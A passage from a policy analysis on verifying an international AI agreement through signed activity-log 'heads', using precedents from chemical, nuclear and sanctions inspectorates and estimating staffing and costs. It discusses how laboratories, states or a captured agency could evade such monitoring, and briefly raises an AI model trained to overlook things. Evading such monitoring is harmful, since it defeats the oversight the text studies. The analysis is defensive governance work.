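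The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of its verification annex, sets the timetable. The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to visit at least 12 hours before they land, and it must bring them there within 36 hours of landing. If the two sides can't agree on the site's boundary, they may negotiate for another 72 hours. The state must let the inspectors inside no later than 108 hours after they land, which can be five days after it learned the location.

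Five days gives the inspected state a lot of time to remove or hide evidence. During that time, inspectors watch the exits and may examine departing vehicles, but they may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. That limit may be acceptable when the evidence is a reactor vessel, but a person could carry out a copy of an AI model on a drive in their pocket.

Once the inspectors are inside, the state can limit what they see. It may cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern another way. Like the partly covered log entry described above, the restricted chemical analysis gives the inspectors an answer to one question and little else. But a state that could log off its computers could stop an inspection of an activity log altogether. A treaty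 on AI would need an exception for the machine that holds the log and answers requests for entries.

By 2025 no state had used its right to a challenge inspection. Successive review conferences had asked the OPCW to be ready for one (OPCW, 2025). *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives an example of states' reluctance to request one. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but no official OPCW investigation followed.

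The most detailed draft for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya also works. It would stop training above a set scale, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and require states to gather nearly all AI chips at declared sites.

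Article VII of the draft requires states to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster. This applies to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, declarations of what the chips are doing, and re-runs of declared work. Sensitive sites, such as those of intelligence agencies, might get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. If the treaty's technical body can't get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

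The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues doesn't mention log heads, though they would make its declarations and re-runs more reliable. Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new AI than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. A treaty on automated research has to do the harder check, so it would need access to log entries more than their treaty does.

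Under Article X(3), a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. During that time, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors.

This is far quicker than the chemical timetable, and it closes the gap with the pocket. But the rule on who decides is much weaker, because a challenge inspection needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Read literally, the rule lets either of them veto every inspection of its own laboratories, so the draft's limit of 20 inspections protects only the other parties. Scher and colleagues might reply that neither government would accept a treaty without such a veto, and that each would also keep watching the other by its own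 means.

| Model | Notice | Who can stop the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | 24 hours or a week; none for some visits | Nobody, at the agreed points |
| IAEA special inspection | As soon as possible after consultation | The state, unless the Board's pressure works |
| Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two on a site under inspection | Nobody, though the state may offer another way at some locations |
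| Chemical challenge inspection | 12 hours before landing, then up to 108 | Three-quarters of the Executive Council |
| Article X(3) of the AI draft | 24 hours | Any member of the Executive Council |

The best arrangement for log heads would probably combine the chemical convention's voting rule with the AI draft's deadline, and different levels of access need different notice. Both points are inferences. If the agency already holds yesterday's head, a laboratory can't use a day's notice to change yesterday's entries. It can only destroy them, which the agency would notice. The agency could therefore give the laboratory a day or even a week to hand over entries. A visit to look for hidden chips or an extra cable needs much shorter notice, because somebody can unplug a cable in seconds.

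### Four silent stations in Russia

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Western experts suspected an accident with a nuclear-powered missile. Two days later the CTBTO's stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. All four stations filter particles from the air and measure their radioactivity.

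The stations' operators reported communications and network problems to the CTBTO. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that sending the data was voluntary in any case. Russia had a point legally, because the test-ban treaty was not in force. On 20 August the CTBTO's head announced that Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending the missing data.

How far such a delivery closes the gap depends on what failed, which is hard to tell from Vienna. If only the link failed, the station would have kept measuring and signing, and the late data would be as good as any other. If the measuring also stopped, some of the evidence was lost. Strontium-91, one of the substances that Russia's weather service later reported near the site, loses half its radioactivity in under ten hours, so less than a hundred-thousandth remains after a week.

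Three of the network's seismic stations and one that detects low-frequency sound had recorded the explosion, but because of the silence, the evidence about the radioactive material was missing for a time. A silent log would leave a much larger gap in the evidence, since no other log covers the same work.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's programme

Iran has more than one layer of obligations to the IAEA, and it dropped the voluntary ones first. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) records that Iran's basic safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but had not brought it into force by the end of 2025. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016, under the nuclear deal, and stopped in February 2021 on its parliament's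 orders, after almost three years of American sanctions.

For a while the agency's extra cameras kept recording in Iran's centrifuge workshops, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over only if the sanctions ended. In June 2021, sabotage at a workshop in Karaj destroyed one of its four cameras and badly damaged another. In June 2022, after the IAEA's Board criticised Iran, the government had 27 cameras taken down but left up about 40 that the 1974 agreement required.

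The agency lost its record of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran was making, and of Iran's heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It later reported that it could not restore this knowledge. Even if Iran had released all the old recordings, they would have covered only the time before the cameras were removed.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. An Iranian law suspending cooperation with the IAEA took effect on 2 July, and the agency's remaining inspectors left two days later. Starting in late August, some returned to sites that the bombs had not hit. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November. By then the agency had gone five months without verifying Iran's most highly enriched uranium, which it had last estimated at 440.9 kg.

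Inspectors could still close part of this gap if they found the uranium and weighed it. They could not work out the number of centrifuges as easily, because a finished centrifuge can be anywhere and there was no other complete record of the workshop's output.

Wasil uses an earlier stage of the Iranian case to argue that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot enforce. The OPCW had the same limit in Syria. Its members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked anything tougher in the Security Council. No access clause can make a government admit inspectors once it has decided to refuse them, but the treaty can settle in advance what a refusal means.

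The bombing of Iran also gave other states a reason to fear declaring their sites, because it hit places that the IAEA had been inspecting. The problem is worse in Scher and colleagues' draft, which tells states to gather their chips at known locations, partly so that others can disable them if necessary, and whose Article XII allows military strikes as a last resort. A monitored state would notice that the inspectors' records of its sites could also be used to choose targets. Log heads are less of a worry because they don't reveal where anything is.

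### If the heads stop arriving

As with the six-month interruption discussed earlier, a laboratory that stops sending heads can rewrite its recent entries before it sends the next one. The log can then pass every mathematical test even though its record of the gap may be worthless.

The agency could prevent most of this by placing a small, sealed witness device of its own on the laboratory's site. The device would have its own clock, and would check and sign a head every minute whether or not the line to headquarters worked. A year of heads for one log takes up about 3.7 GB. When the line came back, the device would send what it had stored, which would close the gap completely. If the device were missing or its seal were broken, the agency would know that it was not dealing with an ordinary network fault. This goes further than the arrangement at the Russian stations, where the host state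 runs the equipment.

Without such a device, the agency can still calculate an upper limit on the amount of unrecorded computing. A laboratory with 10,000 chips that goes silent for 150 days has at most 36 million unaccounted-for chip-hours. Inspectors could compare that figure with the electricity the site used, but they could not take back whatever the laboratory had learned. Unlike uranium, which has to be physically moved, a better training method can leave the country in an employee's memory.

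Two existing texts show how a treaty could penalize a laboratory that stops sending log heads. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the Board may report a state to the Security Council when the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material, even without proof that anyone has. Article VII of the AI draft goes further and requires chips to be switched off when verification fails. If a treaty combined the two, a laboratory whose heads stopped arriving would have a short time to repair the fault, then a visit within 24 hours, and then an order to power down. If it disobeyed, all parties would receive a report.

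Resident inspectors are supposed to confirm the shutdown, but a state that has stopped supplying log heads may well have sent them home. Other governments can still check from outside whether a data centre is shut down, much more easily than they can check what a running one is computing. Wasil and colleagues list infrared satellite images and estimates of power use among the methods that need no permission. A large data centre gives off a great deal of heat when it is running and very little when it is off. An operator might try to hide the heat by pumping it into a lake, but that is hard to arrange at a site that is already being watched.

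The duty to send log heads should also bind every party from the treaty's first day. Russia could call its data voluntary and Iran could stop applying its Additional Protocol because the agreements involved were not in force for them. If negotiators put the duty in an optional protocol to win early signatures, they should expect parties to stop sending the heads during the first serious dispute.

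### What the seat state must promise

Police in the country that hosts the agency's servers could in principle seize them. International organisations therefore sign headquarters agreements with their host countries. Austria has one with the IAEA and another with the CTBTO's preparatory commission.

Headquarters agreements make the organisation's premises "inviolable", which means that local officials may not enter without the consent of its head. The organisation's archives are usually inviolable too, wherever they are, so courts can't order it to produce them. The host also promises to protect the building and to give priority to its supply of electricity and other services. An agency for log heads would want an explicit right to use encryption and run its own communication links, as well as visas for staff and delegates from every party, including parties the seat state dislikes.

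Staff get immunity for what they say, write and do in their official work, and it continues after they leave. Without it, a prosecutor in the seat state could threaten an employee with prison for refusing to sign a false log head. The immunity normally wouldn't protect somebody who sold the signing key, because that isn't an official act. The agency's director can also waive the immunity.

Inspectors need protection in the monitored state as well. The IAEA's standard agreement requires each state to grant the agency and its staff the immunities they need to do their jobs. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention states that chemical inspectors there have diplomatic privileges. For an agency that keeps logs, this protection should also cover inspectors' laptops and the sealed devices they leave behind.

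These rules were written when archives were kept on paper. The phrase "inviolable wherever located" seems to cover a rented server in another country, and a lawyer for the agency would certainly argue that it does, but the company that owns the server has to obey its own government. Under the CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, providers subject to American jurisdiction can be required to hand over data they control even if they store it abroad. A provider might comply before the agency could object. The country where the server stands may also have signed no agreement with the agency.

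Documents can lose their protection once an organisation gives them to others. After the International Tin Council collapsed in the 1980s, Britain's highest court held that papers the council had deliberately given to outsiders no longer counted as part of its archives. This would be a problem for inspectors' notes but hardly matters for heads, which the agency should send to everyone anyway.

Legal immunity also does not stop hackers. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a headquarters agreement with Switzerland, but in January 2022 it found that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people on servers there.

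A keeper of heads needs to protect its signing key much more than its archive. A foreign court that obtained a copy of every head would learn little that the parties don't already know, but if a government could make a cloud company use the agency's key, it could produce false cosignatures. The key should therefore be kept in hardware that the agency owns, inside its inviolable headquarters. Copies of the heads can be stored almost anywhere, including in a commercial cloud.

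### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A state can also get legal protection for records it keeps in another country. Estonia runs most of its government online and has to consider what would happen if Russia occupied it. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases in a government data centre there, an arrangement known as a "data embassy". The copies include the population register, the land register and the treasury's accounts.

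Luxembourg supplies the building, power and guards for Estonia's servers. Estonia controls the servers, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the space that holds them or search the data without Estonia's permission. The two countries needed a special agreement because the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies, and it isn't clear that a rack of servers with no diplomats counts as one.

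The agency could easily keep a second archive outside its seat state, under an agreement that gives the servers the same protection as its headquarters. The heads from 30 logs would total 110 GB a year and take up a small part of one rack. If the seat state broke its promises, the agency could publish from the second site.

A bolder use of data embassies would be to store the log entries themselves there. A monitored state could put its laboratory's sealed mirror in a neutral country, on premises under its own legal control. The host could not search the machines, and the agency's seals on the cabinet would prevent the monitored state from opening them secretly. Inspectors could read chosen entries there without entering the laboratory, and could continue to do so after a quarrel, as long as the monitored state's consent was not required each time. The mutually verified data centre that Harack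 and colleagues propose would presumably need a similar legal status.

Estonia's example gives only modest support for this, because Luxembourg is its ally in the European Union and NATO, and Estonia can delete its own data at any time. A great power would have to give up that freedom and send its laboratories' secrets abroad, which would break Cankaya's rule that confidential data never leaves the site. For rivals, a version that holds only the log heads looks achievable, but one that also holds the entries probably has to wait until they trust each other more.

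## Could powerful members control the agency?

Powerful states have used international agencies for their own purposes, often without breaking any rule. They can choose or remove an agency's leader, veto decisions, withhold money, lend staff, supply intelligence selectively, or impose sanctions on the agency and the companies that serve it. If an agency kept log heads, its checks would be harder to manipulate because anyone with the heads could repeat them. Its budget, staff and inspection reports would still be as vulnerable to pressure as any other agency's.

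### How the OPCW lost its first director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. In May 2000 its members reappointed him by acclamation for a second four-year term. In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to call for his resignation. According to the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, 17 members voted in favour, 5 voted against and 18 abstained, so the motion fell short of the two-thirds it needed.

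The United States then requested a special session of all the member states. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions didn't count, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the states taking part had voted for it.

American officials accused Bustani of poor financial management, negligence and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that they really wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have complicated the case for an invasion. He also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its dues if he stayed. The tribunal made no finding on the threat, but it found that the members had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States and that their stated reasons were "extremely vague".

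The tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, set the dismissal aside in July 2003. It held that members may not end a director's term at their own discretion, because that would leave officials open to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a hearing before an independent body. Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, received his lost salary and €50,000 for moral injury.

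The ruling came 15 months after the dismissal, and someone else had been running the OPCW since then. A treaty on AI should therefore require the hearing to take place before a director can be dismissed. It could also limit the director to one long term, perhaps seven years, because a director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the governments that can grant it.

### Voting a monitor out of existence

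From 2009 a panel of experts monitored the UN's sanctions on North Korea, and the Security Council had to renew its mandate every year. In March 2024, after the panel had reported on suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia, Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team, but it can't speak for the UN.

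Russia could stop the panel's work without having the power to rewrite its findings. An agency that keeps log heads should have a mandate that continues until the parties agree to end it, so that a deadlock can't shut it down. It should also be able to cosign a head or announce a failed proof without a council's permission.

### Unpaid bills

A member can also put pressure on an agency by paying late. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, Reuters, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. The OPCW's work destroying banned munitions in Syria might also have to stop.

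The IAEA has a similar problem. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee in May that €124.2 million was outstanding, nearly a third of the regular dues for 2025. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times co-written by a former chief of staff to two IAEA directors general. The piece says the delays amount to bullying.

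A government can also pay late because of a budget quarrel at home, but the effect on the agency is the same. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* describes an earlier crisis, in 2023, when the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said he might be unable to pay salaries or keep the lights on.

The usual penalty for not paying is mild. IAEA members lose their vote if they fall more than two years behind, and The Korea Times piece credits this rule with preventing long defaults. But the United States lost its vote at the CTBTO in May 2007, when it owed $38 million and was responsible for nearly a quarter of the budget, according to The Washington Times (2007). On 23 August 2026, CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) listed 95 states as having paid that year's dues in full and 27, including China and Russia, as having paid in part, but did not include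 the United States in either group.

Voluntary payments can also give members influence. Rich members have held down the IAEA's regular budget since the 1980s, and the agency has come to rely more on extra money that governments give for programmes they favour. In an AI agency, the United States and China might each pay for more inspections in the other country while underfunding those at home. The treaty could bar donors from choosing which laboratories their money is used to inspect.

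A reserve fund would help with late dues. A reserve worth one year's budget would cover the gap for four years if a member paying a quarter of the budget stopped paying, or for two years if that member paid half. The agency should also keep the money for its log heads separate, because the archive costs so little that it should keep running even when the agency can't afford to send out inspectors.

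### Borrowed staff and borrowed secrets

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began work in Iraq in 1991 to find and dismantle the country's weapons of mass destruction. Governments lent it most of its experts and usually kept paying them. UNSCOM watched suspect sites with remote cameras that sent pictures to Baghdad by radio relay. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the relay system and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

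Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made its complaints hard to dismiss. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. The UN replaced UNSCOM with a body whose inspectors were on the UN's own payroll.

The witness devices and sealed mirrors proposed earlier would resemble UNSCOM's relays, since an outside body would install them in a sensitive building and they would send signals out. A laboratory would have good reason to suspect a device built by one of its government's rivals. To address this, the agency could deliver two identical devices, let the laboratory choose one to take apart, and then install the other.

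A government can also influence an agency by choosing which secrets to share with it, even if all of them are true. From 2005, the United States gave documents to the IAEA that appeared to describe nuclear weapons work in Iran. The IAEA received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer accusations that it couldn't fully examine.

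An agency shouldn't refuse such tips. Scher and colleagues point out that intelligence from governments helped the IAEA uncover secret enrichment in Iran and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. With logs, the agency could use a tip without relying on it as evidence. It could include the suspicious entry among its random requests, so the laboratory wouldn't know that anyone had pointed to it. The inclusion proof would show that the entry was genuine, and the accused state could see all the evidence against it.

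### Sanctions on a court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and similar offences. The United States is not a member, but in February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the court's officials after it issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eleven judges and prosecutors.

Companies under American jurisdiction risk penalties if they serve a person on the list. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court as a whole. One sanctioned judge described losing accounts with several American companies, and an online travel firm cancelled the judge's hotel booking in France. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's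 office software with an open-source package from Germany.

An agency for log heads could prepare for this fairly cheaply. Ordinary computers and open-source software can check and store the heads, and the agency could buy spare machines from more than one country. It would also need a bank that could pay its staff without going through the United States.

The agency's ability to read log entries would be harder to protect, because some of the best AI models for reading them come from the laboratories it would inspect. A laboratory or its government could cut off the agency's access. An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, would keep working on the agency's own machines, although inspectors would have to check that its developer had not trained it to overlook things.

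### A council of two

The draft treaty on superintelligence by Scher and colleagues openly gives the most powerful members control. Article III creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General. The Council sets policy and adopts the budget. It appoints the Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Council members pay for the regular budget. All proactive decisions need consensus, and each Council member can veto any decision of the technical body.

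In an emergency, the Director-General may immediately change some technical rules, such as the permitted size of a training run. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them.

If a recall counts as a proactive decision, neither government could dismiss a Director-General alone, which is better protection than Bustani had. But either could block a renewal and then block every successor, leaving the post empty. Together they could dismiss a director, and Article III would not require them to give a reason or hold a hearing. If they split the budget equally, either could halve it by not paying.

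Under Article X(4), the United States and China also each run their own verification effort. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Scher and colleagues believe that both governments will insist on verification based on their own analysis, and that several efforts make the whole system more reliable. They also keep the Council small so that it can respond quickly.

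The two governments would probably demand to judge the data for themselves, since neither is likely to rely on a secretariat's word for its security. The CTBTO's members also insist on this, but in the CTBTO every member gets the data.

The promise to hold nothing back also conflicts with other parts of the draft, including another paragraph of Article X that protects the identity of whistleblowers and allows disclosure only when strictly necessary. Read literally, X(4) would have the technical body send a Chinese engineer's report of a hidden data centre to the Chinese government, along with the engineer's name if it had it. Governments would also be reluctant to share intelligence, since anything the United States gave the technical body would reach China too. The obvious fix is to exempt the identity of sources.

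States outside the Council have a different objection. If inspectors visited a French laboratory, their findings would go to the two governments whose companies are its strongest competitors. Article IX also provides for the United States and China to interview researchers and to place auditors inside some high-risk organisations. The Council may invite other states to its debates, but they would have no vote. States would probably object in much the same way to OpenAI's idea of a US-led body with China as a member.

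Scher and colleagues leave room for more states on the Council. They expect most countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure if necessary, but accept that other major powers will join only if it suits their interests. For log heads, meeting the outsiders' demand would have no drawback, because the agency can send the heads to everyone. Inspection results contain secrets, so giving the raw material to no government would be safer than giving it to the two with the most to gain.

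### The right to challenge a finding

The outsiders' complaint has some support in the history of arms control. A team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South studied 128 agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database at Uppsala University and coded each for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the demands of reporting and compliance) and recourse (the ability to challenge a finding).

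Across the agreements, inspectors' access and the burden on states rose almost together, but the inspected states' power to reply rose less. The team also found that bilateral agreements concentrated on inspection and heavy obligations, whereas multilateral ones offered more consultation and weaker rights to inspect.

The coding records which mechanisms an agreement contains, but not which states they apply to. The team's example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which looks almost mild by its coded mechanisms even though it puts the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons and doesn't subject the other states' arsenals to the same scrutiny. The team therefore added two questions that the data could not answer: whether a treaty rests on consent, and whether a state can refuse or leave without losing everything.

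A treaty right may also go unused, as challenge inspections have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. And a state can contest a finding through diplomacy even without a treaty procedure. So the pattern is a reason to include a right of appeal, but it doesn't show that weak appeals caused power to concentrate. The team also argues that unequal treaties are unstable. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, built a bomb and gained standing from it. A state excluded from an AI treaty might be tempted to do the same, although the team notes that leaving would not protect it from a dangerous AI built elsewhere.

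The right to reply matters most when one state accuses another, and states tend to give those cases to institutions. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 mechanisms from the Uppsala data. Institutional bodies handled 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, but only 21 per cent of all the mechanisms. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, though the difference is large.

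If the agency wrongly accuses a laboratory of rewriting its log, the laboratory can refute the charge by publishing the consistency proof, which anyone can check. It has no such proof when an inspector misreads an entry, so the treaty should let the laboratory's government attach a reply to the report and ask a second team, from different countries, to read the same entry. The inspection would have to continue in the meantime so that a laboratory could not use the appeal to delay it.

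### Verifiers without laboratories

The agency could also recruit its inspectors mainly from countries that have no leading AI laboratory. *AI needs trust*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a state with such laboratories might go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on their rivals. Australia, for example, has no frontier laboratory to favour and no frontier programme that could use stolen secrets.

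According to the article, Australia rescued the test-ban treaty in 1996 by taking it to the UN General Assembly after a single state blocked the consensus that negotiators needed. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country.

Australia's record shows diplomatic skill and technical experience, but the Lowy Institute piece concedes that China and the United States would not trust Australia equally, because it is an American ally. Even if an Australian inspector had no use for a Chinese training method, the US government would. Australia also has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, and a government that wants such investment has a reason not to annoy the companies behind it.

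A country without AI laboratories has one less motive to cheat, but other motives remain. Inspectors from Australia could work beside inspectors from countries with closer ties to China, and neither group could issue a report alone. An inspector's nationality matters much less for log heads, because a head contains no training method to steal and a computer in any country can check it.

### What a captured agency could do to the heads

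If one powerful member does gain control of the agency, the other parties are in a much stronger position when they also receive every head from another source, such as a public website or the laboratories. The table assumes that they do.

| What the agency does | What other holders of the heads can detect | What only rules can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to cosign | The head is valid | How long the refusal lasts |
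| Delays cosigning | Late dates, and whether one country's heads are always late | Excuses for a single delay |
| Cosigns a split view | Two cosigned heads with the same size and different roots | Claims that a thief used the key |
| Leaks | Nothing | What the agency collects and who may read it |
| Withholds | Missing heads | Suppressed tips and inspection findings |
| Misdescribes | A false account of a proof | A false account of an entry or a motive |

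An unjustified refusal would hurt a rival's laboratory most if the treaty counted chip-hours after a refused head as undeclared, as suggested earlier. The treaty should cancel this penalty if other parties check the proof and it passes. It should also require the agency to sign its refusals and give reasons, because the agency could later deny sending an ordinary web error code, which is unsigned. One agency's refusal would matter less if the treaty let any quorum of several witnesses validate a head.

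If only the agency received a friendly laboratory's heads, delays in signing them could give the laboratory time to rewrite recent entries. Sending copies directly to others prevents this. The copies also make favouritism visible, because each log produces 1,440 heads a day, enough to show a pattern. If the agency normally signs American heads in two seconds and Chinese heads in 20 minutes, anyone can calculate the difference, though a single slow hour could be a network fault.

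The agency can't create a split view alone, because each version of the head also needs the laboratory's signature. If the two colluded, the other parties could still catch them by comparing heads. Suppose 50 honest parties each compare their head with that of one other party, chosen at random. If only one of them has been given a different head, that party's own comparison reveals the split. If they have been divided into two groups of 25, the chance that all 50 comparisons miss the split is (24/49)⁵⁰, far less than one in a trillion. The two conflicting heads, each signed by both the laboratory and the agency, would be evidence against them.

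The agency could also help a laboratory by cosigning a new head with an old date. Parties that had stored the heads as they arrived would notice that this one was missing from their records. A party that had kept only the daily roots suggested earlier, each of which covers every head the agency received that day, would also be able to detect the false date.

Log heads don't help detect leaks, because copying a file doesn't change them. The heads contain little worth leaking, but inspectors would see log entries, and the agency might know the names of whistleblowers. The best protection is not to collect such material or bring it to headquarters. The agency could also keep its own activity log of which inspector opened which entry, and send that log's heads to the monitored states. It then couldn't secretly erase the record of a visit, though an inspector could still remember what an entry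 contained.

If the agency stopped forwarding a laboratory's heads, the other parties would notice the gap within minutes, but they would not notice if it withheld an inspection report or a whistleblower's letter. The treaty could require inspectors to send every party a short notice at the end of each visit, before the director has seen the full report. Whistleblowers could send the hash of their letter to several governments, which would not reveal the letter's contents but would later prove that it had existed.

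The most useful abuse for a powerful member would probably be to have an inspector misdescribe a log entry. If the inspector described a forbidden training run as routine testing, the heads would still match and every proof would pass, whereas any government could disprove a claim by the agency that a failed consistency proof had succeeded. A laboratory falsely accused of a violation could clear its name by opening the entry to a third country, with some loss of secrecy, but it would have no reason to do so if the false report cleared it. Inspectors from both sides of the main rivalry should therefore have to sign the agency's reports, and any inspector who disagrees should be free to tell all the parties.

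## Could the agency hire and keep people able to do the work?

An agency that only kept log heads could easily hire people to run its servers. If it also read log entries, it would need people who can tell a routine experiment from a forbidden one, and AI companies pay such people several times what international agencies pay their inspectors.

| Job | What it takes | Who does similar work now |
|---|---|---|
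| Running witness servers and protecting keys | Keeping a small service online and following strict procedures | Operators of website certificate logs |
| Investigating a failed consistency proof | Reading log software and telling a bug from a stolen key or fraud | Engineers who investigate security breaches |
| Examining logging equipment | Finding hidden changes to chips, cables and seals | Laboratories that test bank cards, and the IAEA's equipment specialists |
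| Judging what AI agents did | Understanding what an experiment was for and what it could lead to | Researchers at AI companies and a few government institutes |

### One server, office hours

Small teams already run public certificate logs. In *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, Filippo Valsorda writes that his firm, Geomys, runs a log called Tuscolo for $10,000 a year, including hardware, data-centre space and bandwidth. benjojo, whose company runs Tuscolo jointly with Geomys, expected it to be about 50 times cheaper than established logs. A log needs only one server, with four processor cores and 2 GB of memory. It must be up 99 per cent of the time over three months, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime, and Valsorda thinks one person working business hours could probably manage that.

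One server is also enough for a much busier log. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues most of the web's certificates, recorded all its certificates in three experimental logs for a year. McPherrin (2025) reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that a single server comfortably handled each log's new entries.

A witness does even less work, because it checks heads and never handles the entries. According to *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks offers witnesses as a courtesy to other engineers, and its testing witness accepts up to ten requests a second. The 30 logs assumed earlier would together send one request every two seconds.

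These services are not built to the standard a treaty would need. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test witness that runs in the same process as some of the firm's own test logs. It keeps its keys in software on an encrypted disk, and its monitoring doesn't page anyone if the witness stops. The Google team behind transparency.dev was still preparing its production witness. A treaty agency would need separate machines, keys in dedicated hardware and staff on duty overnight, because 22 hours of downtime would delay 1,320 heads from each log.

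The staff would have to unlearn at least one ordinary habit, restoring systems from backups, which takes an afternoon to teach. Valsorda warns that backups are useless for a log because they would return it to an earlier state. By the same reasoning, a witness restored from yesterday's backup would have no record of the heads it had signed since, and might sign a conflicting one.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them. The agency would need about 15 employees to keep two people on duty, so that nobody handles a key alone, and to have a few managers. At an assumed $200,000 each for pay, pensions and offices, they would cost $3 million a year. That is 300 times the cost of Tuscolo, and nearly all of it pays for people to be available.

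### Bugs and sealed boxes

Many failed proofs would probably have innocent causes. IPng Networks retired one of its own certificate logs because of a software bug. An investigator would use the archived heads to find where a log changed, then read the software and server records to find out why. Experienced security engineers can do this, and five might be enough for 30 logs.

The treaty could make investigators' work easier by requiring laboratories to use open-source log software. McPherrin lists four compatible programs for certificate logs. Investigators could study the code in advance and ask outside engineers about a bug without revealing anything from the laboratory's log.

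Specialists who can examine the equipment are harder to find. They have to notice a swapped chip or a second cable, and many of the best ones work for weapons laboratories or intelligence agencies. The IAEA has used sealed cameras for decades, but it still needs outside support to detect and deal with breaches of its unattended equipment, according to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026).

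### Was that experiment forbidden?

Suppose an inspector reads in a log that an AI agent changed the order of a small model's training examples, ran 40 tests and kept the best result. The agent may have been tuning a customer's model, which the treaty allows, or looking for a better way to train the laboratory's next large model, which the treaty forbids. The log entries could look almost the same in both cases. To tell which the agent was doing, the inspector has to know which results from small models tend to carry over to large ones, what a customer would plausibly want, and what other laboratories are trying.

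Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same computers can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector therefore has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which a laboratory test can't settle. Chemical inspectors seldom face this difficulty, because a test can show whether a sample contains sarin.

An AI inspector's knowledge also goes out of date faster than a chemical inspector's. The chemical treaty's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspector who left research three years ago might mistake a new training method for a routine adjustment.

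### A budget for 30 logs

Existing agencies give a rough idea of what a full inspectorate would cost. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. For 2026 its members approved €33.2 million for verification and planned 210 industry inspections (OPCW (2025)). Dividing the whole verification budget by those inspections gives about €158,000 each, which is too high because the budget also pays for other work. At that rate, monthly visits to 30 laboratories would cost about €57 million a year.

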